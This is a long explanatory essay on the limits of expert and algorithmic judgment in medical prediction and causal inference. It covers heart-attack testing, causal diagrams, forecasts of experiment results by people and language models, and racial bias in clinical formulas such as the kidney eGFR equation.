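At a cut-off of 4, the six other items seem to have added little to the doctor's opinion, since the difference in sensitivity amounts to about three patients. At a cut-off of 2, the score detected many more clots but also raised many more false alarms.

Rules without such an item can do worse. The revised Geneva score for embolism uses only objective findings. In a 2013 study of 1,038 patients, also in the review, it had a sensitivity of 89%, close to the doctors' 90%, but a specificity of 33%, compared with their 58%. A difference in caution can't explain that gap, because the two methods missed nearly the same share of clots. The Wells score had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 60%. In this study, at least, the doctors knew something that wasn't in the list of objective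 findings.

These comparisons don't show what happens when doctors use a rule alongside their own judgment. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomised studies that compared care with and without diagnostic rules. Most measured doctors' decisions rather than patients' health, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three respects.

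### Whom to test for a heart attack

A comparison of accuracy can show that doctors make mistakes without showing which cues misled them. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, and Ziad Obermeyer, a physician, tried to identify those cues in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They studied emergency patients who might have had a blocked artery in the heart. Doctors can check for a blockage with a stress test or by threading a thin tube into the arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on patients' medical records and outcomes to predict which patients had a blockage that needed treatment with a stent or bypass surgery. They then compared its predictions for other patients with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

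Doctors tested many patients whom the model classified as low-risk, and those patients rarely benefited. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. These decisions are harder to judge, because an untested patient has no test result, and the doctor may have noticed something reassuring that was missing from the record. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to the patients afterwards. Untested high-risk patients went on to suffer serious heart problems, and some died, as one would expect from the model's predictions.

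They checked this conclusion with a natural experiment. Hospitals test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift on that basis. Among patients at high predicted risk, those who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die. Across all patients, more testing had no clear benefit, presumably because much of it went to people who didn't need it.

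Doctors who test too much because they fear lawsuits or earn money from tests should still test the highest-risk patients first. The doctors in the study tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, so they ranked patients incorrectly as well as setting the wrong threshold for testing. In the lens model's terms, they weighted the signs wrongly or inconsistently.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found evidence that doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that stand out or fit the popular picture of a heart attack, above all chest pain. Chest pain is a valid cue, unlike the staring eyes in the Chapmans' drawings, but it influenced doctors' decisions to test more than its link with actual risk justified.

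The doctors' decisions looked as if they came from a simpler model of risk, one that used fewer variables than the best predictions required. The information they neglected was spread across many details of patients' histories, most of them weak predictors individually, rather than concentrated in a single symptom.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on the psychology of these errors suggestive. The natural experiment supports their claim that doctors tested the wrong patients, but it varied how much testing was done, not the symptoms, so it can't show why a doctor chose one patient over another. Doctors may also appear to overweight chest pain partly because they were responding to details that weren't recorded, such as how a patient described the pain.

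## Telling causes from correlates

Most of the tests described so far measured prediction. Researchers can test causal judgments by using a treatment that can't work, so that the true effect is zero, or by asking people to forecast the result of a randomised experiment.

People can be wrong about a cause in at least three ways. They can name something that has no effect, as psychiatric geneticists did with the candidate genes for depression. They can name a real cause but get the direction of its effect wrong, expecting it to lower a risk that it raises. Or they can get the direction right but misjudge how large the effect is compared with those of other causes.

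### From arrows to adjustments

When experts help with observational research, they often draw a causal diagram instead of estimating effects themselves. Analysts use its arrows to decide which variables to adjust for, or hold constant when they compare people. The usual rule is the backdoor criterion, which *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* sets out for an exposure X and an outcome Y. Under this rule, analysts adjust for enough variables to block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X, but not for anything that X causes.

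Suppose X is taking a heart pill regularly and Y is dying within five years. Heart failure may make patients both skip pills and die, so it is a confounder, and analysts should adjust for it. If the pill works by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, like body mass in the red meat example, and analysts should not adjust for it.

A collider is a variable that two others both cause. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, warn that adjusting for one can introduce bias. For example, a clinic might have 100 patients, with 25 in each combination of taking or skipping their pills and being gravely ill or not, so that the pills and the illness are unrelated. If the 25 who are gravely ill and skip their pills stop coming, an analyst who studies only the remaining patients will find that 25 of the 50 pill-takers are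 gravely ill and none of the 25 non-takers are, which makes the pills look dangerous.

The analyst often can't tell from the data which role a variable plays. If the pill affects blood pressure but an expert draws the arrow from blood pressure to the pill, the analyst will mistake blood pressure for a confounder and adjust for it.

### A benchmark with a true effect of zero

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in 1966, tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack and gave 2,789 of them a placebo. In 1980, its investigators compared men who had taken at least 80% of their placebo capsules with men who had taken fewer. Within five years, 15% of the first group had died, compared with 28% of the second. A capsule with no drug in it should not prevent deaths, so epidemiologists take the true effect of taking the placebo to be zero. Any gap in deaths that remains after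 adjusting for other differences between the groups therefore measures the adjustment's error.

Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial shrank the gap only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Teachers still use the result to warn students that patients who follow their treatment are not comparable with patients who don't, whatever the analyst adjusts for.

Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, identified a problem with the original analysis. When a man missed a clinic visit, the investigators had counted him as taking no capsules. But men who had just missed a visit died at 1.8 times the rate of those who had not, so some men were probably recorded as not taking their capsules because they were dying. Murray and Hernán used each man's last recorded value instead.

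The 1980 analysis also left out changes in health during the trial, because no method for handling them existed yet. Men with angina or heart failure were more likely to stop taking their capsules and to die. Murray and Hernán dealt with this by weighting the men. Suppose 100 men develop heart failure, and 40 of them keep taking their capsules while 60 stop. Each of the 40 then counts as 100/40, or 2.5 men, and each of the 60 as 100/60, or about 1.7 men. Each group now represents 100 men with heart failure, so heart failure can't explain a difference in deaths between the groups.

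| Analysis | Gap in five-year deaths, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1980, unadjusted | 13.1 |
| 1980, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 9.4 |
| 2016, unadjusted | 11.0 |
| 2016, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 7.0 |
| 2016, adjusted for later changes as well | 2.5 |

The interval around the final estimate runs from −2.1 to 7.0. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, then used a method that accounted for when each man died, and got estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points. These estimates are close to zero, but most of their intervals also include a gap of 10 points, so the data can't show precisely how much bias remains.

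### Which list to write first

Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, used the same trial to compare several methods for deciding which variables and arrows to include in a diagram. They built one diagram with each method and adjusted for the variables that diagram implied.

When Debertin and colleagues adjusted only for values from the start of the trial, all the diagrams led to similar, biased estimates. When they also adjusted for changes during the trial, the best diagram was the one that focused on prognostic factors, which affect a patient's chance of dying. They recommend that anyone drawing a diagram by hand begin by listing all of these factors.

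This works because every confounder affects the outcome, so a complete list of the outcome's causes includes all the confounders. Some causes on the list will affect deaths but not whether men take their capsules. Adjusting for those makes the estimate more precise and adds no bias.

A list of reasons why men skip capsules would also include every confounder, but the other items on it can do harm. Suppose that adherence depends equally on two unrelated things, how convenient the clinic is and how healthy the man is:

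adherence = convenience + health

Suppose patients' adherence to taking capsules is the sum of their health and the convenience of taking them, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. Nobody has measured health, each unit of health adds one unit of survival, and the capsules add nothing. A regression of survival on adherence gives a slope of 1/2, which is their covariance (1) divided by the variance of adherence (2). All of this slope is bias, because the capsules have no effect. If the analyst adjusts for convenience, the remaining differences in adherence all come from health, and the slope rises to 1. An expert who said that convenience affects adherence would be right, but adjusting for it doubles the error.

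Doctors may also find the first list easier to write, because they have studied what kills heart patients but may never hear in the clinic why a patient skips a pill.

### Novices with algorithms

Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer the arrows of a causal diagram from data, using patterns of correlation that some diagrams would produce and others would not. In *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?* (2025), Gururaghavendran and Murray tested whether a novice could use these algorithms in place of an expert. They ran four common ones on 39 characteristics of the men in the placebo group, with a range of settings that a novice might choose.

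When the analysis used only values from the start of the trial, adjusting for the variables that the algorithms selected removed about 36% of the bias, which matches Murray and Hernán's reduction from 11.0 to 7.0 points. When later changes were included, adjusting for the algorithms' variables left more bias than adjusting for those the trial's experts had chosen. The results also depended heavily on the settings, and only about half of the analyses were compatible with the true effect of zero. Some of the output contained loops, in which a variable ends up causing itself, so the user had to decide how to simplify it. Specifying the time order of the variables made the diagrams easier to interpret.

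The experts did better, but this is one dataset, with so few deaths that the intervals are wide. Everyone who reanalysed it also knew the right answer in advance, which could have influenced when they stopped refining their methods. Like any negative control, the benchmark can't reveal a failure to notice real effects.

### Arrows without reasons

Researchers who publish a causal diagram seldom explain where its arrows came from. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 diagrams from four prestigious medical journals. The researchers who drew them gave no grounds for the arrows in 50 diagrams, cited published evidence for 11, and said that evidence existed but did not cite it for another 11. Tennant and colleagues found citations even less often in an earlier sample from a wider range of journals, where only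 8 of 144 diagrams came with a citation for any arrow.

None of the studies in that earlier sample reported checking the diagram against the data, although a partial check is possible. In the invented town, for example, a link between stained fingers and lung disease among smokers would mean the diagram was missing something. But this kind of check often can't show which way an arrow should point.

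Deng and Du also found that in 39 of the 72 cases, the researchers did not make the adjustments their own diagram required. Some left out a confounder, usually because they had no data on it. Others adjusted for variables that were not confounders or did not appear in the diagram. Deng and Du did not examine how this affected the results, but it means an estimate could be wrong even if the diagram is right.

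Analysts' estimates can differ for reasons that have little to do with their causal beliefs. Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy from the same data, three times each. With few constraints, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. This spread rose to 4.0 points when the teams were told which research design to use, partly because some did not follow the instructions. It fell to 2.4 points when they were also given already cleaned data.

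### How well people place the arrows

In *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023), Petersen and colleagues compared causal diagrams by two subject experts with an algorithm's output, using data on Danish men from 1953 to 2017. The algorithm found some of the experts' links, especially direct links they were confident about, but missed others. It also proposed links the experts had left out, most of which seemed plausible on later inspection.

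That is encouraging, but an unmeasured confounder could create the same false link in both the data and the experts' experience. The later inspection is even weaker evidence, because people readily accept a link that sounds right.

In *Causal Order* (2023), Vashishtha and colleagues compared people's causal judgments with small published networks. The 15 participants had undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. One network has only four arrows, which run from smoking and pollution to lung cancer, and from lung cancer to breathlessness and an abnormal X-ray. When participants judged one pair of variables at a time, they made an average of 4.3 errors, counting every arrow they added, omitted or reversed, which looks very poor for a network this small.

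But someone who knew all the facts would have made four errors. Asked whether smoking causes breathlessness, that person would say yes and draw an arrow, although the effect runs through cancer. They would also draw arrows from smoking to the X-ray, and from pollution to both breathlessness and the X-ray. The participants drew arrows consistent with the true causal order, although some left a variable unconnected. So they mostly knew the order but had trouble telling direct effects from indirect ones.

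To choose adjustments, an analyst may only need to know which variables come before the exposure. If the diagram includes every confounder, adjusting for all of these variables can remove the confounding. But if a confounder is missing, adjusting for some of them can make the bias worse, as adjusting for convenience did in the clinic example.

People did worse on a seven-variable network about respiratory disease, where their judgments of pairs produced an average of three loops. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people about the original eight-variable version. They broadly agreed on some links and disagreed widely on others. Some participants were confident in almost every answer, while others' confidence varied from question to question. Experts had drawn the reference networks, so a "correct" arrow in these tests is one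 that matches an earlier expert's opinion.

### Forecasting a vaccination campaign

A randomised experiment provides a better standard for checking people's causal judgments. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested eight sets of text messages on 3.66 million customers of CVS Pharmacy, a US chain. All the messages reminded people to get a COVID-19 booster. One set also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy with the taxi service Lyft. Others added something cheaper, such as a suggested appointment time or the local infection rate. In the control group, which received no messages, 5.09% of people got a booster at the pharmacy within 30 days.

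The researchers then described the experiment to 199 laypeople and 163 behavioural scientists with doctorates, told them the control group's rate, and asked them to forecast the rate for each set of messages. The table shows the increase over the control group in percentage points. It uses the median forecast for the free rides and a typical forecast for the seven sets of reminders.

| | Laypeople's forecast | Experts' forecast | Actual increase |
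|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders with a free ride | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.97 |
| Reminders without a ride | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.06 |

Both groups got the direction of the effect right, since every set of messages increased vaccinations, but overestimated its size. The laypeople's forecasts were 6 to 21 times too high, and the experts' were 2 to 7 times too high. Milkman and colleagues point out that reminders have had larger effects in other studies, where more people were getting vaccinated to begin with. The forecasters may have remembered those effects without adjusting for the low vaccination rate in this study.

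Both groups also expected the free ride to do the most good, but a reminder with a free ride worked no better than the reminder alone. The forecasters had reason to expect a benefit, because people who live farther from a vaccination site are less likely to get vaccinated, and the White House had backed a similar offer in 2021. But the link with distance is a correlation, and people who live far away may differ in other ways. The trip also takes time even when the ride is free. Everyone in the experiment had been vaccinated before, so lack of transport was probably not what stopped most of them.

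The forecasts of which messages would work best were poor too. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was −0.01 for laypeople and 0.24 for experts. But this is a weak test of whether people can rank messages. With only eight sets of messages, the 95% interval around the experts' correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the best and worst sets differed by only 0.26 percentage points, so there was little difference to predict. A 2021 megastudy by Milkman and others was a fairer test, because it compared 54 programmes for getting people to visit the gym. Outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

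### When experts forecast well

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope obtained better forecasts in a 2018 study. They paid about 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the incentive. Some people earned money for each hundred presses, some earned money for charity, and some only heard how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results for three levels of pay and asked them to forecast the results for 15 other treatments.

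The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, because individuals erred in different directions and their errors partly cancelled. Professors did no better than junior researchers, and experts who were cited more often or worked in the relevant field did no better than other experts.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked students and online workers for forecasts. The experts were better at forecasting the number of key presses, but no better at ranking the treatments. Knowing the research seems to have helped the experts judge the scale of the effects more than their relative size. The experts in the vaccination study also judged scale better, overestimating every effect by less than the laypeople did.

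The key-pressing task was easier to forecast, partly because the forecasters had three results to anchor their guesses and the treatments differed a lot, with averages from about 1,600 to about 2,200 presses. Most people also have some idea of how they would respond to more money for a dull task, whereas a pharmacy's customers may not even read the text.

### Forecasts from language models

Language models can now make forecasts of this kind. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. They predicted each effect by comparing the simulated answers under different conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.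 In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts in forecasting the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender, while the older GPT-3.5 did not.

Experiments outside surveys may be harder for language models to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. A model's training data may also have included an experiment's results, in which case its prediction is partly recall.

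In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested AI models on results that came out after their training data ended, so the models could not have seen them in training. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, received the plans for 21 studies and forecast 862 effects. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for simply predicting the average effect from the other studies. By squared error, its forecasts were about 39% better than that simple guess. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and forecasts tended to be less accurate when a model gave a wide range for an effect.

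This result suggests that much of the information needed to forecast an experiment is already in its plan and in existing writing, most of it by people. If so, individual forecasters go wrong partly because they don't recall or combine what is known in their field, which resembles Dawes's complaint about how people combine cues. The result doesn't show that the models beat experts, because Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same effects.

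### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. Patients with frequent extra beats have a higher death rate than others, and cardiologists in the 1980s believed that the beats could set off a fatal rhythm. To prevent sudden death, doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats.

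The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to confirm the benefit of suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs. Its investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they first planned a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only benefit. They gave patients the drugs for a trial period and kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to continue on encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo.

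After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The death rate was more than twice as high among patients on the drugs, even though the drugs were having the effect doctors had prescribed them for.

The cardiologists had used fewer extra beats as a proxy for a lower risk of death. This was unsafe because heart damage causes both extra beats and deaths, so the two go together even if the beats are harmless. The drugs suppress the extra beats, but they also affect the risk of death by another route, probably by slowing the electrical signals in a heart with a poor blood supply, which can start a fatal rhythm. The trial doesn't prove that extra beats are harmless, since a larger harm from the drugs could hide a small benefit from suppressing the beats. The doctors were right that extra beats predicted death,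 but observing more untreated patients would not have revealed what the drugs did.

The investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine, which they had reason to hope was safer. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

Even so, people seem to judge the direction of an effect better than whether a particular cause matters or how much, at least when the route from cause to outcome is short and familiar. The vaccination forecasters knew that reminders would help, but wrongly thought that free rides would help more, and overestimated every effect. Dawes's experiments with random weights suggest the same for prediction. People are less reliable at identifying causes, which they do well for familiar sequences such as smoking, cancer and breathlessness, but badly when they have only a plausible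 mechanism, as with the genes for depression. They are worst at judging the size of effects, although the average of many forecasts can rank effects well when they differ a lot.

In medicine, a treatment often affects a patient's survival through many steps, and expert judgments about the direction of the effect are much less reliable. In 2012, Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed 743 randomised trials that compared a new treatment with an established one. Researchers presumably thought the new treatments were promising enough to test, but these did better only slightly more than half the time. Trials tend to take place where doctors are unsure, so these cases were harder than most, but they are also where people most want an expert's opinion.

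## When human-chosen features carry bias

A choice of variables can work well on average but badly for some groups. The person choosing may pick a poor stand-in for the outcome, include a feature for a doubtful causal reason, or leave out something that matters most to people earlier researchers did not study. Researchers have examined an example of each in American medicine, and race is central to all three.

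### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

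Among patients whose scores were at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

The software did not use race. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, all of which are relevant to a patient's health. The problem was that the developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which health systems treated as a measure of need. Care for sicker people costs more on average, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting transport or time off work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

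The software was nearly unbiased in predicting cost. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A review of the inputs would have missed the problem, and so would a test on held-out data that used cost as the outcome. The assumption that spending reflects need was also common in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

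Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
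| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, using the same inputs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

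Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame.

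A count of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost, but it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who have trouble getting care. It also can't show who would benefit from the programme, which is a causal question. Health systems avoid that question by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly requires an infusion, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests weak kidneys, but it can also mean the patient has a lot of muscle.

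An influential 1999 formula for estimating kidney function included race for statistical reasons. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the formula's developers considered 16 variables, including ethnicity, and fitted the formula to 1,070 patients by stepwise regression. Black participants had higher creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function, so the formula raised their estimates. The increase was 21.2% in the 1999 formula and 15.9% in a 2009 successor, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

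Researchers proposed that the difference exists because Black people have more muscle on average. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the race term, cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle mass than white Americans. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, says that nobody had formally tested this explanation. It also cites an American analysis in which the adjustment for race shrank from 20% to 3.3% once the formula included body composition. That would make race mostly a proxy for body composition. But in 2021, researchers who accounted for many other influences on creatinine still found that a formula without race systematically misclassified people.

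Even if the muscle explanation is right on average, it is a poor reason to use race for an individual. The formula raised the estimate for a slight Black patient by the same percentage as for a muscular one, and did not raise it for a muscular white patient. Critics also objected that race is a social category, which clinics record inconsistently, and that adjusting for it could delay care. In the US, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The 2009 formula's adjustment for race raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to get sicker before starting to accumulate waiting time.

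The adjustment was also too large. When Lesley Inker and colleagues tested the 2009 formula, it overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black people and 0.5 in others, according to Physician's Weekly.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) describes a task force that two US kidney organisations set up in 2020. Some people thought removing race from the eGFR formula would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable had no scientific merit. In 2021 the task force recommended a new formula based on creatinine, age and sex, and the national transplant network required it from July 2022.

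In Inker's test, the new formula underestimated kidney function by a median of 3.6 units in Black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. The difference in error between the groups grew from 3.2 units with the old formula to 7.5 with the new one, and it changed direction.

A better input does more to solve the problem. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, and estimates based on it need no race term. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, formulas that used both substances had the same average error for Black and non-Black people, 1.8 units in the same direction. The interval for Black participants was wide, though, so their true average error could be several units in one direction or a few in the other.

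### After the kidney formula changed

In January 2023 the transplant network began compensating people already on the waiting list. As the transplant registry SRTR explains, hospitals had to find Black candidates whose estimate had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdated their waiting time to the date of that estimate.

More than 21,000 candidates gained time, a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. These results come from a study of 181,314 candidates that compared rates before and after the policy without random assignment, a design HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental.

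An earlier report by UNOS (2024), which ran the network, found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but also in every other group, so the policy may not be the reason.

CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received the correction in the following year. Some of the others would not have qualified, either because the candidate's kidney function was never in the affected range or because the hospital had no old test result to prove that it had been.

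The new formula may also have drawbacks. According to *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (2025), one projection implied 11% more diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults and 20% fewer among other adults. The formula tends to overestimate kidney function in the second group, so some of the lost diagnoses would be real cases. For Black patients, *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* warns that a more severe diagnosis can rule someone out as a living donor or restrict access to scans that use certain drugs. These are predictions about who will cross a threshold and don't show how many people have been harmed.

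### Race in a birth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth. In 2007 a US research network published a calculator that estimated the chance of a successful attempt from age, body mass index, obstetric history, and race and ethnicity. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise identical white women. *Automating Racism* explains that women with scores below 60% who attempted a vaginal birth had twice the complication rate of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor could therefore treat 60% as a cut-off, and the lower scores could then affect Black and Hispanic women's care.

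The calculator had no clear biological rationale for its race terms. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* recounts critics' argument that race was a proxy for the effects of racism on health. If Black women's attempts at vaginal birth fail more often partly because of poor care, a calculator that lowers their predicted success uses the effect of that care as a reason to discourage them from trying. The developers released a version without race in 2021. In *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth* (2024), Nittur, Reyes and Marshall found that race and ethnicity added little to the calculator's ability to classify their patients.

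Removing the race and ethnicity terms seems to have changed little in practice. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found no change in how often US women attempted or achieved a vaginal birth after a caesarean, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Doctors may not have relied much on the terms, or may have continued to practise as before.

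Attempts also remained less successful among Black women (67.0%) than among white women (77.2%). The race terms had therefore reflected a real difference in outcomes. These rates do not show what causes that difference, and deleting race from the calculator did not address those causes.

### What the X-ray grade left out

Black Americans with arthritis of the knee report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the standard way of reading X-rays may miss something inside the knee. Radiologists usually grade the damage from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations.

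In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation on 4,172 patients with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other standard features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images they had not used in training.

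On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% (interval 33% to 56%).

The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within each racial group, which it could not have done merely by recognising race from the X-ray and using it to guess at pain. How much of the gap a network accounted for also depended on who was in the training data. Networks trained without Black patients accounted for about 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for about 4.9 times as much.

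The grade can affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. When Pierson and colleagues simulated a simple rule for surgery that required severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified using the radiologists' grade and 22% using the network's score. They did not observe how surgeons decided, or whether the additional patients would have benefited.

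The study also used data from only one research project, so the network still needs testing elsewhere. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained. Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features of the knee the network was using, so radiologists can't simply add them to the scale. The result shows that the images contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, but a pattern that predicts pain may not cause it.

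### Which features people consider fair

One way to decide which features an algorithm may use is to ask the public. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a program that helps judges decide whether to release defendants on bail. Participants rated the fairness of using ten kinds of information from the program's questionnaire. The table shows some of the answers from the 196 participants who were online workers. The other participants, who were more representative of the country, ranked the features similarly but agreed with one another less.

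| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

In a pilot survey, people most often justified their answers by whether the information was relevant (74% of responses). They also mentioned whether it was reliable (more than 40%) and whether it caused the outcome (a similar share). *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that covers six studies of input features, lists the same considerations as the most important. It also reports that people thought it less fair to use race or political affiliation than age or health.

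Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked participants to rate eight properties of each feature, including whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail, whether the defendant could change it, and whether belonging to a legally protected group could cause it. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over all the options) to 1 (everyone gives the same answer). Agreement on the causal properties was below 0.5 for every feature. It was below 0.2 on whether membership of a protected group could cause the feature and on whether using the feature would harm such groups. Participants agreed more about relevance, reliability and privacy, at least for some features.

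These scores can make people seem more divided than they are. When the researchers counted all seven possible answers separately, even the fairness of using current charges scored only 0.46, because the 95% who called it fair differed on how fair it was. But a score below 0.2 is still low. The question about causes was also vague, since almost anything "can" cause someone to breach bail.

A single formula used each participant's eight ratings to predict whether that person would call a feature fair, and it was right about 88% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people share much of their moral reasoning and disagree mainly about the facts. They hope data might settle the factual questions, so that surveys would be needed only for the moral ones.

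That hope is reasonable for whether a feature predicts missed court dates, but much weaker for whether it causes them, because data alone often can't show which way causation runs. People may also decide first that a feature is unfair and then rate it as irrelevant and harmless to leave out. That would produce the same accurate formula without any shared chain of reasoning. The survey measures disagreement but doesn't show who was wrong, because it did not compare anyone's causal beliefs with evidence about defendants. Still, an engineer who took instructions from one participant could easily have received the opposite instructions from another.

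### Why deleting a feature may not remove its influence

People most often want to exclude race, sex and religion, but a model can recover much of a deleted feature from correlated ones. Suppose a bank has approved 70% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally reliable applicants from group B. Each group has 500 applicants, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the north of the city. An engineer deletes the group label and trains a model to imitate the bank's decisions using only the district. The bank approved 320 of the 500 applicants in the north, so the model gives everyone there a 64% chance of approval, compared with 46% in the south.

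The average chance is now 60.4% for group A and 49.6% for group B, so the gap is still more than a third of the original 30 points. If the remaining features together identified the group correctly for 95% of people, the gap would be about 24 points, even though the model never saw the label.

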